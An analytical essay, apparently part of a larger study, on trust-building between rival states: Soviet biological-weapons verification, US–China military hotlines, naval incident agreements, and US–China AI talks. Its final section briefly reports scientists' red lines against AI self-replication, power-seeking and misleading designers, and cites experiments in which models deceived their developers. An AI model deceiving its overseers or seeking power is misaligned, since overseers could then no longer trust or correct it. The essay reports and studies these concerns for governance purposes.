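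Gorbachev's earlier concessions on missiles and troops revealed little about laboratories that foreign inspectors never entered. In *The Soviet biological weapons program*, Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn conclude that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but that the US and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September the American, British and Russian governments issued a joint statement, reproduced in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia declared that it had ended offensive research. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews, as long as visitors respected trade secrets. American and British sites would later receive comparable visits. The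 governments left visits to military sites to a working group, which never arranged any.

The British government told Parliament that American and British experts had visited five non-military Russian sites by January 1994 (Hansard 1994). Kelly reports that at three of them the experts found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production plants in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. But the two sides settled on a legal definition of a site, which kept the experts out of neighbouring buildings that also worried them.

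In February 1994, Russian teams visited two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States. In March, they visited Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Evans Medical handled Russian requests for access comfortably, with help from a team of British government advisers.

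In 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their past weapons programmes. Russia's account, six months later, fell far short of what they expected. Russia continued to refuse access to its military laboratories, and American and British leaders had other business with Yeltsin that seemed more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, about the process. He received no answer, and the talks ended.

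### Soviet doubts about American compliance

A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw dilapidated storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and at Fort Detrick in Maryland they saw partly dismantled test chambers. Soviet officials then claimed that the United States had a "mothballed capability" that it could bring back into use.

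Kelly dismissed this as an obvious attempt to match Western complaints. He had reason to be suspicious, because a deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in these visits later defected and confirmed that the Soviet side had been deceptive. But an honest sceptic could have reached the same view of Pine Bluff, since old equipment doesn't show why its owner kept it. A wartime anthrax plant in Indiana, for example, was kept because demolition cost too much.

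The claim was also made almost twenty years after Soviet leaders enlarged their programme, so it does not show what they believed at the time. If they thought the Americans were cheating, they faced a security dilemma and may have seen their own programme as a precaution. The surviving evidence is not enough to establish whether they thought so, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

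American secrecy later gave critics grounds for complaint. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on American biodefence research that pushed the limits of the convention. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to the United Nations. The omission was particularly damaging because the declarations were a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

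### The protocol that Washington rejected

From 1995 the members of the convention negotiated a protocol to make compliance easier to check. The draft combined declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected breaches. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states were ready to use the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes would make it acceptable.

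The speech *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) describes two obstacles that apply well beyond this treaty. One is that biological equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military uses. For example, a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Chemical equipment is also dual-use, but relatively few plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. Inspectors can therefore list and visit these plants, and an unlisted one would attract suspicion. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites.

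Even a thorough visit may do little to resolve doubts about a site. Suppose an inspector is 60% sure that a site is innocent, and that 50% of guilty sites and 30% of innocent ones look suspicious. A visit that finds nothing suspicious raises the inspector's confidence to about 68%, and one that finds something suspicious lowers it to about 47%. Three clean visits in a row would raise it to about 80%, but only if the hosts could not prepare for them.

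Supporters of the protocol replied that it only had to make a cheating government less sure it could hide its cheating, not prove anyone's innocence. Mahley thought visits to a small and almost random selection of sites would deter nobody. The visits to Russia give each side some support. Inspectors found evidence that their hosts wanted to keep from them, but they knew where to look because Pasechnik had told their governments.

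The other obstacle is that inspections expose secrets unrelated to weapons. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces more cheaply than its competitors. Hosts can cover equipment or close rooms, but this makes protecting a trade secret look much like hiding a weapon. Kelly found that such limits increased suspicion in Russia. He also believed that the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the American decision in 2001. Evans Medical's experience suggests that good preparation could have reduced this problem, but one successful visit is weak evidence that a worldwide system would work.

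Leonard, who had negotiated the original convention, told Congress two weeks before Mahley's speech that completing the imperfect protocol would improve American security (Mahley 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Some other governments also made agreement difficult by holding out for demands that would have weakened the text. But Washington went further than rejecting one draft. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Members still had no agreed definition of verification more than twenty years later, according to *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

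### Laboratories and data centres

AI development has both problems. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to attack computer networks, and a visitor could not tell which by counting the chips. An AI company's training methods and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would also be extremely valuable to a competitor.

But training frontier AI is easier to find than biological work. It takes very large data centres with conspicuous power supplies, and few companies can afford them, so it is closer to the chemical plants Mahley described. AI becomes harder to find after training, because people can copy a finished model and run it on far less equipment. Computers can also keep detailed records of their work, and researchers are developing ways to check those records without exposing the secrets in them.

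An AI agreement would probably also have a different purpose, because governments want to develop AI, whereas the convention bans biological weapons outright. A safety agreement might require developers to run certain tests or maintain safeguards, and inspectors could check much of that without guessing at anyone's intentions.

Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for biology. Kelly thought the visits to Pfizer were unlikely to compromise its commercial interests, and Washington and Moscow were not competing over drug production methods. Inspectors in a rival's AI laboratory could learn how to build the systems that give the rival its lead. An AI accident might also be easier to conceal than the Sverdlovsk accident was. Meselson's team could use graves, relatives' memories and airport weather records, but the best evidence of an AI accident may be in computer logs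 that the developer controls.

### Scores for 1972–2001

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Weak in Moscow, mixed after 1990 | The programme grew under the ban, and officials later resisted its exposure |
| Awareness of costs | Weak | Soviet officials responded to the Sverdlovsk deaths with a cover-up |
| Evidence of good faith | Weak | Signing was cheap, and the visits exposed deception |
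| Perceived gains | Weak to moderate | Promised help with converting Russian facilities never came |
| Talks take place | Yes | Governments agreed on the convention and the 1992 statement |
| Talks survive a shock | Partial | The convention survived the exposure of Soviet cheating, but the three-way talks lapsed |
| Procedure works in use | Partial | Visits found evidence but never reached military laboratories |
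| State limits its conduct | Yes for Washington, no for Moscow before 1992 | The United States gave up its weapons before the treaty; Russia's later conduct is uncertain |
| Officials see the rival differently | No lasting improvement | The visits left both sides with new grounds for suspicion |

States agreed to the convention when most of the conditions were weak, so a signed treaty is poor evidence that the conditions were present. The visits are harder to judge because they achieved something. They confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, and some Biopreparat sites dismantled equipment or switched to other work, although Russia's economic troubles may have mattered as much as the inspectors.

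In 2002, Kelly called it "remotely possible" that Russia had truly ended its programme. If so, Russia had no way to convince anyone, because it refused to open the military laboratories.

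## Crisis telephone lines between the American and Chinese militaries

When ships or aircraft of two rival states collide by accident, a telephone line lets one government quickly tell the other that it meant no attack. The United States and China have set up several such lines since 1998, but Chinese officials have often declined to talk on them during a crisis. It is therefore uncertain whether these lines make rivals less hostile or whether officials talk on them only when relations are already good. If the lines do reduce hostility, at least some calls made when relations are bad should improve them.

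### The leaders' line and the collision of 2001

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet almost every year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. War on the Rocks reports that the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents that April. President Clinton used it within weeks to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022).

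The link was less useful when the two countries were in dispute. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Clinton asked to speak to Jiang, who did not take a call until a week later.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Chinese officials put off talking to American officials for more than twelve hours, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Meanwhile, the American Pacific Command announced the collision before officials knew all the facts, and China publicly blamed the United States and demanded an apology. These public statements meant that neither government could back down without embarrassment.

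The two governments settled the dispute with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. It did not apologise for the collision, and neither side insisted on deciding who had caused it. In *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, Haenle (2021), a former White House director for China, points out that national leaders had to intervene directly to defuse the dispute.

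### The defence line of 2008

The two militaries agreed to set up their own line in February 2008, after years of American requests. One side asks for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though they can talk immediately if both are willing. In Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023), David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened afterward.

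In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The Americans called, but "no one answered," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy. "It just rang." Officials spoke about 24 hours later. Haenle, who was at the White House at the time, says that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the incident. Both accounts can be true if the conversation was useful but came a day late. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper 2020) cites one count that the two sides used the telephone line only four times up to 2014.

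The best evidence that the defence line is useful comes from autumn 2020. A theory had spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands to help his re-election, and Chinese forces held large exercises and raised their readiness. American officials told their Chinese counterparts directly that they planned no attack. On 29 October a Chinese defence spokesperson publicly rejected the rumours. The International Crisis Group, which interviewed a former Pentagon official involved, credits the defence line with an important part in dispelling them.

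The episode is some evidence that crisis lines can work even when relations are bad, as they were in 2020. But the American denial was weak evidence of good faith, because a government planning a surprise attack would also have denied it. What American forces were doing, or the fact that October passed without an attack, may have persuaded Chinese officials as much as the denial did.

### Suspensions from 2022 to 2024

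China shut down a range of dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, which Washington said was for spying and Beijing said was for weather research. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023) quotes a Chinese spokesman, Tan Kefei, as saying that the American use of force "did not create the due atmosphere". Chinese officials had received the request and gave a reason for refusing it, so the equipment had evidently worked.

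Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military contacts, though these remained limited, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The maritime safety talks restarted in April 2024 after a gap of more than two years. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control. Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Kulacki (2024) argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that the disappointing results of earlier talks may also have contributed to the suspension.

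Two months after that suspension, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific and the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea spoke by video or telephone. China was therefore willing to suspend one set of talks to punish the United States over Taiwan while continuing another.

The channels have mostly depended on the state of relations, though. Most of them came out of presidential summits in 1998 and 2014, and most of the interruptions followed quarrels. Washington has interrupted contact as well. It cancelled a visit to China by Secretary of State Antony Blinken over the balloon, and the Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019. Cancelling a meeting is an easy and visible way to protest, and less dangerous than sending ships.

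### The American case for open lines

American officials see a crisis line as a way to keep accidents from escalating. If a commander does not know why a plane has crashed or a missile has been fired, he may assume the worst, and a short conversation could correct him before he acts. On this view, the line matters most when trust is lowest. After the refused call in 2023, the Pentagon told CNN (2023) that both countries needed open lines to manage their relationship responsibly. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, worried that a collision like the one in 2001 would happen again in a much more hostile climate.

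Some Americans think China's military sees danger as useful. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Chinese officers "want us to be anxious and nervous" so that American patrols become harder to sustain. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, lends this view some support, writing that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve".

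### The Chinese objection

Chinese analysts regard the presence of American forces near China's coast as the cause of the danger. One told the International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Zhang, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, argues in *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management* (2025) that China emphasises preventing crises, while the United States emphasises managing them afterwards and so excuses its own provocations. China Daily reported that Foreign Minister Qin Gang made a similar complaint in March 2023, saying that American talk of "guardrails" meant that China should not respond when attacked.

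A reliable line could also make provocation safer. If American commanders know that they can explain away an accident by telephone, they have less reason to keep their distance. Stokes and Cooper, both American, take this logic seriously and trace it to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that deterrence often depends on a risk neither side fully controls. They worry that the same effect could lead China's leaders to put more pressure on their neighbours if those leaders are confident that the United States will not escalate.

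Suppose each American patrol has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a serious crisis, and a good line would halve this to 1 in 2,000. The objection would then hold only if the line led the United States to more than double its patrols. A hundred patrols would bring an average of 0.1 crises without the line and 0.05 with it. If the United States ran 300 patrols because it had the line, the average would rise to 0.15.

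There is little sign that American patrols depend on the lines. American freedom-of-navigation operations in the South China Sea rose from one in 2015 to ten in 2020, according to press reports, while military exchanges between the two countries fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year. Chinese analysts could fairly reply that these figures do not show what Washington would do if the lines became reliable.

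They also argue that trust must come first. A 2021 opinion piece in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that China finds it impossible to use the line without political or military trust. Moscow and Washington exchanged messages over their own link in 1967 despite having little trust in each other, so a call does not strictly require it. But trust affects whether the other side believes the caller. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials reportedly shared intelligence about the Russian build-up with Chinese officials, who suspected a trick to divide Beijing from Moscow.

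Chinese opinion varies. Hu Bo, a maritime specialist at Peking University, has proposed a line between regional commanders, and Zhang wants lines at several levels, with someone answering at any hour.

The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing answers calls when it fears immediate escalation and ignores them otherwise. The autumn of 2020 fits this pattern, and the exercises and raised readiness are evidence of Chinese fear apart from the call itself. In other cases the argument risks becoming circular, because the only evidence of fear is that Beijing answered. The conclusion could also mislead an American commander, since a government preparing to fight might ignore calls too. Stokes and Cooper suggest that some of the silence is less deliberate, because authority in Beijing is too divided for officials to answer quickly.

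### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships also had a history of dangerous encounters. The United States proposed talks about them in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of 1972. Each side agreed to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. According to FAS, they exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review the agreement. In a 1973 protocol, they also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's civilian ships.

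Naval officers led these reviews, which continued through several periods of poor relations. In 1980, when relations had deteriorated sharply, a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the United States should use the annual review to seek redress over Soviet conduct towards an American landing ship, the Harlan County. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The delegation declined the more lavish social events but held the meeting.

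The evidence that incidents fell is encouraging but thin. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) says that they "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade. This is a general judgement rather than a count, and much of the decade was a period of détente, when both navies may have been more careful anyway. The improvement was not permanent. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the US Navy used the 2016 annual meeting to complain about several aggressive Russian passes. The annual meetings gave officers a place to make such complaints, whether or not the meetings made the two governments less hostile.

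The American–Chinese maritime talks have a similar purpose and a worse record. American officers want to discuss the safe handling of ships and planes, while Chinese officers use the meetings to protest against the American presence. The two militaries created a separate policy dialogue in 2005 to move this argument out of the maritime talks, but in December 2020 they did not hold a scheduled maritime meeting because they could not agree on its agenda.

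The two governments also adopted voluntary rules of behaviour in 2014, which do not cover territorial seas. Since they disagree about where China's territorial seas are, they also disagree about where the rules apply. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer near Gaven Reef, in waters whose status they dispute.

Geography probably explains much of the difference. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other in many seas, so both navies gained from safer encounters. Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States, and Chinese experts complain that the rules mainly protect Americans operating near China.

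### What makes officials answer

Officials are more likely to use a channel if their own forces also need the protection it offers. On China's border with India, for example, local commanders have at least six lines. According to the Jamestown Foundation, these are the only Chinese military hotlines that work without a 48-hour wait. Both armies have troops within reach of each other, and a local commander can deal with a local quarrel without negotiating on behalf of the whole government.

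It is harder to reach someone with authority in the capitals. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, does not sit on the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, so an American defence secretary who reaches him has not reached a decision-maker. In 2021 Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, tried three times to speak to a vice-chairman of the commission rather than the defence minister, and Chinese officials took offence at the breach of protocol. A duty officer with standing permission to confirm basic facts would avoid part of this problem. The officer could say that a crash was an accident and that a search was under way while leaders decided what else to say.

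Even basic information may not get through in a crisis call unless officials have practised giving it. In an unofficial exercise, American and Chinese experts simulated a crisis in which Chinese forces had shot down an American plane by mistake. Only the Chinese team knew it was a mistake, and it did not say so in its first call because it assumed the Americans already knew. The Americans took the lack of detail as a sign of concealment, and learned of the mistake when they asked directly. Officials using the AI incident channel agreed in 2026 could easily make the same error.

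Regular meetings help because skipping one is conspicuous and because the people at each end learn each other's habits. Sedney's holiday greetings show that such meetings are not enough. Officials must also be able to respond without seeming to give in. The 2001 letter made this possible by leaving open who was to blame, but by then both governments had spent days making public demands. A private call before the first public statement would have left them more room to compromise.

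### Scores for 1998–2026

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Weak to moderate | Both wanted to avoid war, but neither would change its conduct near China's coast |
| Awareness of costs | Moderate | Neither side found the risk of a collision intolerable |
| Evidence of good faith | Weak | Reassurances were cheap, and Chinese officials saw American patrols as contradicting them |
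| Perceived gains | Strong in Washington, weak in Beijing until recently | The rules mainly protected American forces |
| Talks take place | Yes | The militaries kept returning to them |
| Talks survive a shock | Mostly no | China suspended them in 2022, and it took a summit to revive them |
| Procedure works in use | Seldom | It helped in 2020, but came late in 2009 and failed in 2023 |
| State limits its conduct | Little | The 2014 rules are voluntary |
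| Officials see the rival differently | No | Each side still blames the other for the danger |

China's interest in crisis channels may be growing. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting, China proposed a memorandum on crisis communication after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, but American officials could not agree on its scope. The Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a joint working group met in early November and that naval officers held their annual safety talks in Shanghai later that month.

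China's navy grew from 110 ships in 2000 to 360 in 2020, so its leaders may now see more benefit in safe encounters. Or they may only be responding to the goodwill of a recent summit. If they have come to value the lines themselves, Chinese officers should still answer during the next quarrel over Taiwan.

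## The first talks on AI between Chinese and Western officials and scientists, 2023–2025

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume military contacts and to have their governments discuss the risks of AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* lists AI among the three key goals they negotiated there. Both countries were also backing general statements on AI. Two weeks before the summit, they had joined a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, as *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* notes, and in March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations.

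Between 2023 and 2025, American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI only once, for one day in May 2024. Over the same period, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met four times and signed a joint statement each time. The scientists had the easier task because nobody expected them to make concessions on chips or weapons.

### One day in Geneva

The officials met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and talked for seven hours, with about nine people on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. All three were middle-ranking officials who could more easily explain their governments' policies than change them.

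The two governments described the agenda for their meeting slightly differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the two sides would discuss how each understood the risks of advanced AI and sought to address them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which carried the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, added global governance and "other issues of respective concern". That last phrase let Chinese diplomats complain about American chip restrictions without leaving the agenda.

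Afterwards each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House reported that the Americans had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but gave no examples. The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full, records a protest against American "restrictions and pressure" and a wish for the United Nations to lead on global governance. An English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), uses the harsher word "repression". Keaten and Chan (2024) of the Associated Press pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that a leading role for the United Nations could sideline the United States. Both governments still called the discussion constructive.

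Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In an interview with WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said his counterparts were "professional and courteous" but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He thinks the United States must lead in every aspect of AI, so he was not a neutral observer of Chinese motives.

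### Who sat at the table

The Americans were suspicious partly because of the people Beijing had sent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

The official lists fit this contrast only loosely. China sent officials from two foreign policy bodies and from its science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission and internet regulator. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. The lists don't show what each official knew or whether they spoke, so Carnegie may well be right about who did the talking. But China would probably have put a diplomat in charge even if it took the risks seriously as well as wanting chips, so the choice of Yang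 was weak evidence of bad faith.

China's interest in technology worried Washington more. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) cited a Washington think tank's view that Beijing would rather discuss developing AI together, while Washington wanted to discuss managing high-risk models. Before the meeting, an American official ruled out joint research. The Carnegie Endowment adds that in 2024 Washington rejected any "chips for safety" exchange, in which it would loosen export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments.

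Some of this wariness came from earlier agreements, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under President Obama, which American officials had come to think put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. But China really was behind in frontier AI and short of chips, so a request for chips reveals little about whether it would keep a safety agreement.

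Beijing had reasons to attend even with no prospect of getting chips. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions and to look like a responsible power. An American official gave a similar reason for Washington to take part, saying other countries would find it more credible if it engaged seriously with China. Both governments could get these benefits just by holding a meeting.

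### What the chip controls told Beijing

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. On 8 May 2024, six days before the Geneva meeting, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make it easier to restrict exports of AI models. American officials said their technology policies were "not up for negotiation", though they were willing to open a channel to discuss them.

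Many in Beijing concluded that safety talks were part of an American effort to contain China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally saw an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". The Global Times called it an "unrealistic fantasy" for Washington to suppress China and still expect it to follow the American lead in dialogue. Zhu, a Chinese scholar quoted by China Daily, thought the new channel could reduce misunderstanding, but that American containment had made it harder to use.

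The chip controls were ambiguous evidence of American aims. American officials said that China was using AI in ways that undermined American and allied security. A government worried only about security might have restricted chips, but a government that wanted to keep China poor and weak would have done so too. Two reasonable officials could therefore draw very different conclusions from the controls, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that American aims are limited to security. If he believes that 70% of governments with limited aims would impose such controls, and 95% of governments that wanted to hold China back, the controls should lower his estimate to 42%. If he believes that only 20% of governments with limited aims would impose them, his estimate should fall to 17%.

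American writing on AI safety could make the ambiguity worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that international cooperation may not be necessary, at least for a time, if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. It adds that an agreement would be easier to verify if export controls kept AI chips in fewer countries. Both points are sensible from Washington's perspective, but a reader in Beijing would notice that the first would let the United States proceed without China's consent and that the second counts China's lack of chips as a benefit.

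Washington tightened the controls again in December 2024, and in January 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. Donald Trump's administration dropped those limits that May. It also blocked the American company Nvidia from selling China its H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed the sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 on similar terms.

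These concessions did little for American credibility. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. A government that wanted to keep China dependent would also have sold it, so the sale was weak evidence of goodwill, like Nixon's withdrawal of a naval patrol to save money. The softer policy of 2025 did not restart the safety talks, which suggests that the controls were not the only obstacle.

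### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Peru on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their governments should approach military AI prudently and responsibly. The fuller wording appears in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a later plan from the newsletter Sinocism, which its author drafted with an AI model.

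Under this agreement, an AI system could still sort satellite data, judge whether an attack was under way or recommend a response, provided that a person made the final decision on using nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times therefore goes too far in describing it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither government agreed to let the other check anything.

The United States had made a similar commitment on its own in 2022. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) reports that a State Department official urged China to match it in May 2024, and that the rapid growth of China's arsenal, from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 500, had made the question more urgent. Before the Geneva meeting, Zhao had said that Chinese experts supported human control but that their leaders found the topic "politically unappealing". This had changed by November. The Geneva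 meeting may have helped, since officials there had stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer, but no published record connects the meeting to the change.

The promise required almost no trust. If either country broke it, the other would be no worse off for having kept a human in charge of its own missiles. In the trust model, being exploited (S) is then about as bad as having no cooperation (P), so the trust threshold falls close to zero. A limit on frontier AI development would require more trust, because a state that kept to it while its rival cheated could fall behind. Sullivan called the nuclear statement "a breaking of the seal". It showed that the two presidents could agree on something about AI, but it was weak evidence of good faith.

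### No second round

After Geneva, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the real verdict on the talks would be whether they continued. Geopolitechs thought a second round likely, and in August 2024, when Sullivan visited Beijing, the Chinese government said that one would follow at an appropriate time. None did. In May 2026 the Geneva meeting was "still the only one so far", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

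Neither government seems to have announced an end to the dialogue or given an official reason for the gap. Sullivan says he advised Trump's incoming team to continue it, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". He was describing political opponents, but their public statements support his account. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China kept promoting the United Nations and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

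The US and Chinese governments held several rounds of trade talks in 2025, beginning in Geneva, and Trump met Xi in South Korea that October. Poor relations are therefore a weak explanation for the lack of talks on AI.

### Four statements by scientists

Unofficial talks on AI started earlier and lasted longer than the official ones. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, had spent seven years in one series of talks on AI and national security when he discussed it in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). That series was therefore about five years old when officials met in Geneva. Its participants mostly talked in private, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety published their conclusions, which show what their participants wanted.

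Four scientists convened the first of these dialogues in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants asked governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability and submit to independent audits. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

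In Beijing in March 2024 they turned to what AI systems themselves must not do. The statement, which Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed, set out five "red lines". No system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
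- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

By the time it met in Venice in September 2024, the group was discussing how governments would enforce such limits. It proposed that states set up national AI safety authorities, agree on how to respond to an emergency, and fund research into verification. Developers of the most capable models would have to show that they were staying within the red lines. Besides scientists, the signatories included people with government experience, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who had led an official expert committee on AI governance.

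The July 2025 statement from Shanghai was about keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The signatories cited experiments in which some models had deceived their developers. They asked for safety assurances from developers before deployment, red lines that outsiders could verify, and more research into systems that are safe by design.

The proposals became more useful to diplomats over these two years. A government could adopt most of the Ditchley proposals alone, but it would need another government to carry out the Venice proposals on emergencies and verification. The proposals also became harder to carry out, because in 2025 nobody had a tested way to verify that a rival's models stayed within the red lines.

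The four agreed texts don't show that Chinese and Western experts in general had come to agree. The organisers invited people who were already worried about these dangers, and a Chinese scientist who thought them fanciful would have had little reason to attend. The signatories kept returning while relations between their governments were poor, but for most of them signing meant little more than a few days' work and some criticism from colleagues.

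### From statements to policy

Several official documents resemble the scientists' statements. Two months after the Beijing meeting, AI companies at a summit in Seoul, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. This promise resembles a red line, but its more obvious source is the thresholds that some Western companies had been writing since 2023.

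On 9 September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework for AI safety that mentions the danger of losing control of AI. The Venice meeting had ended only the day before, so its statement can't have influenced the framework. The earlier Ditchley or Beijing statement could have, but the only evidence is similar wording.

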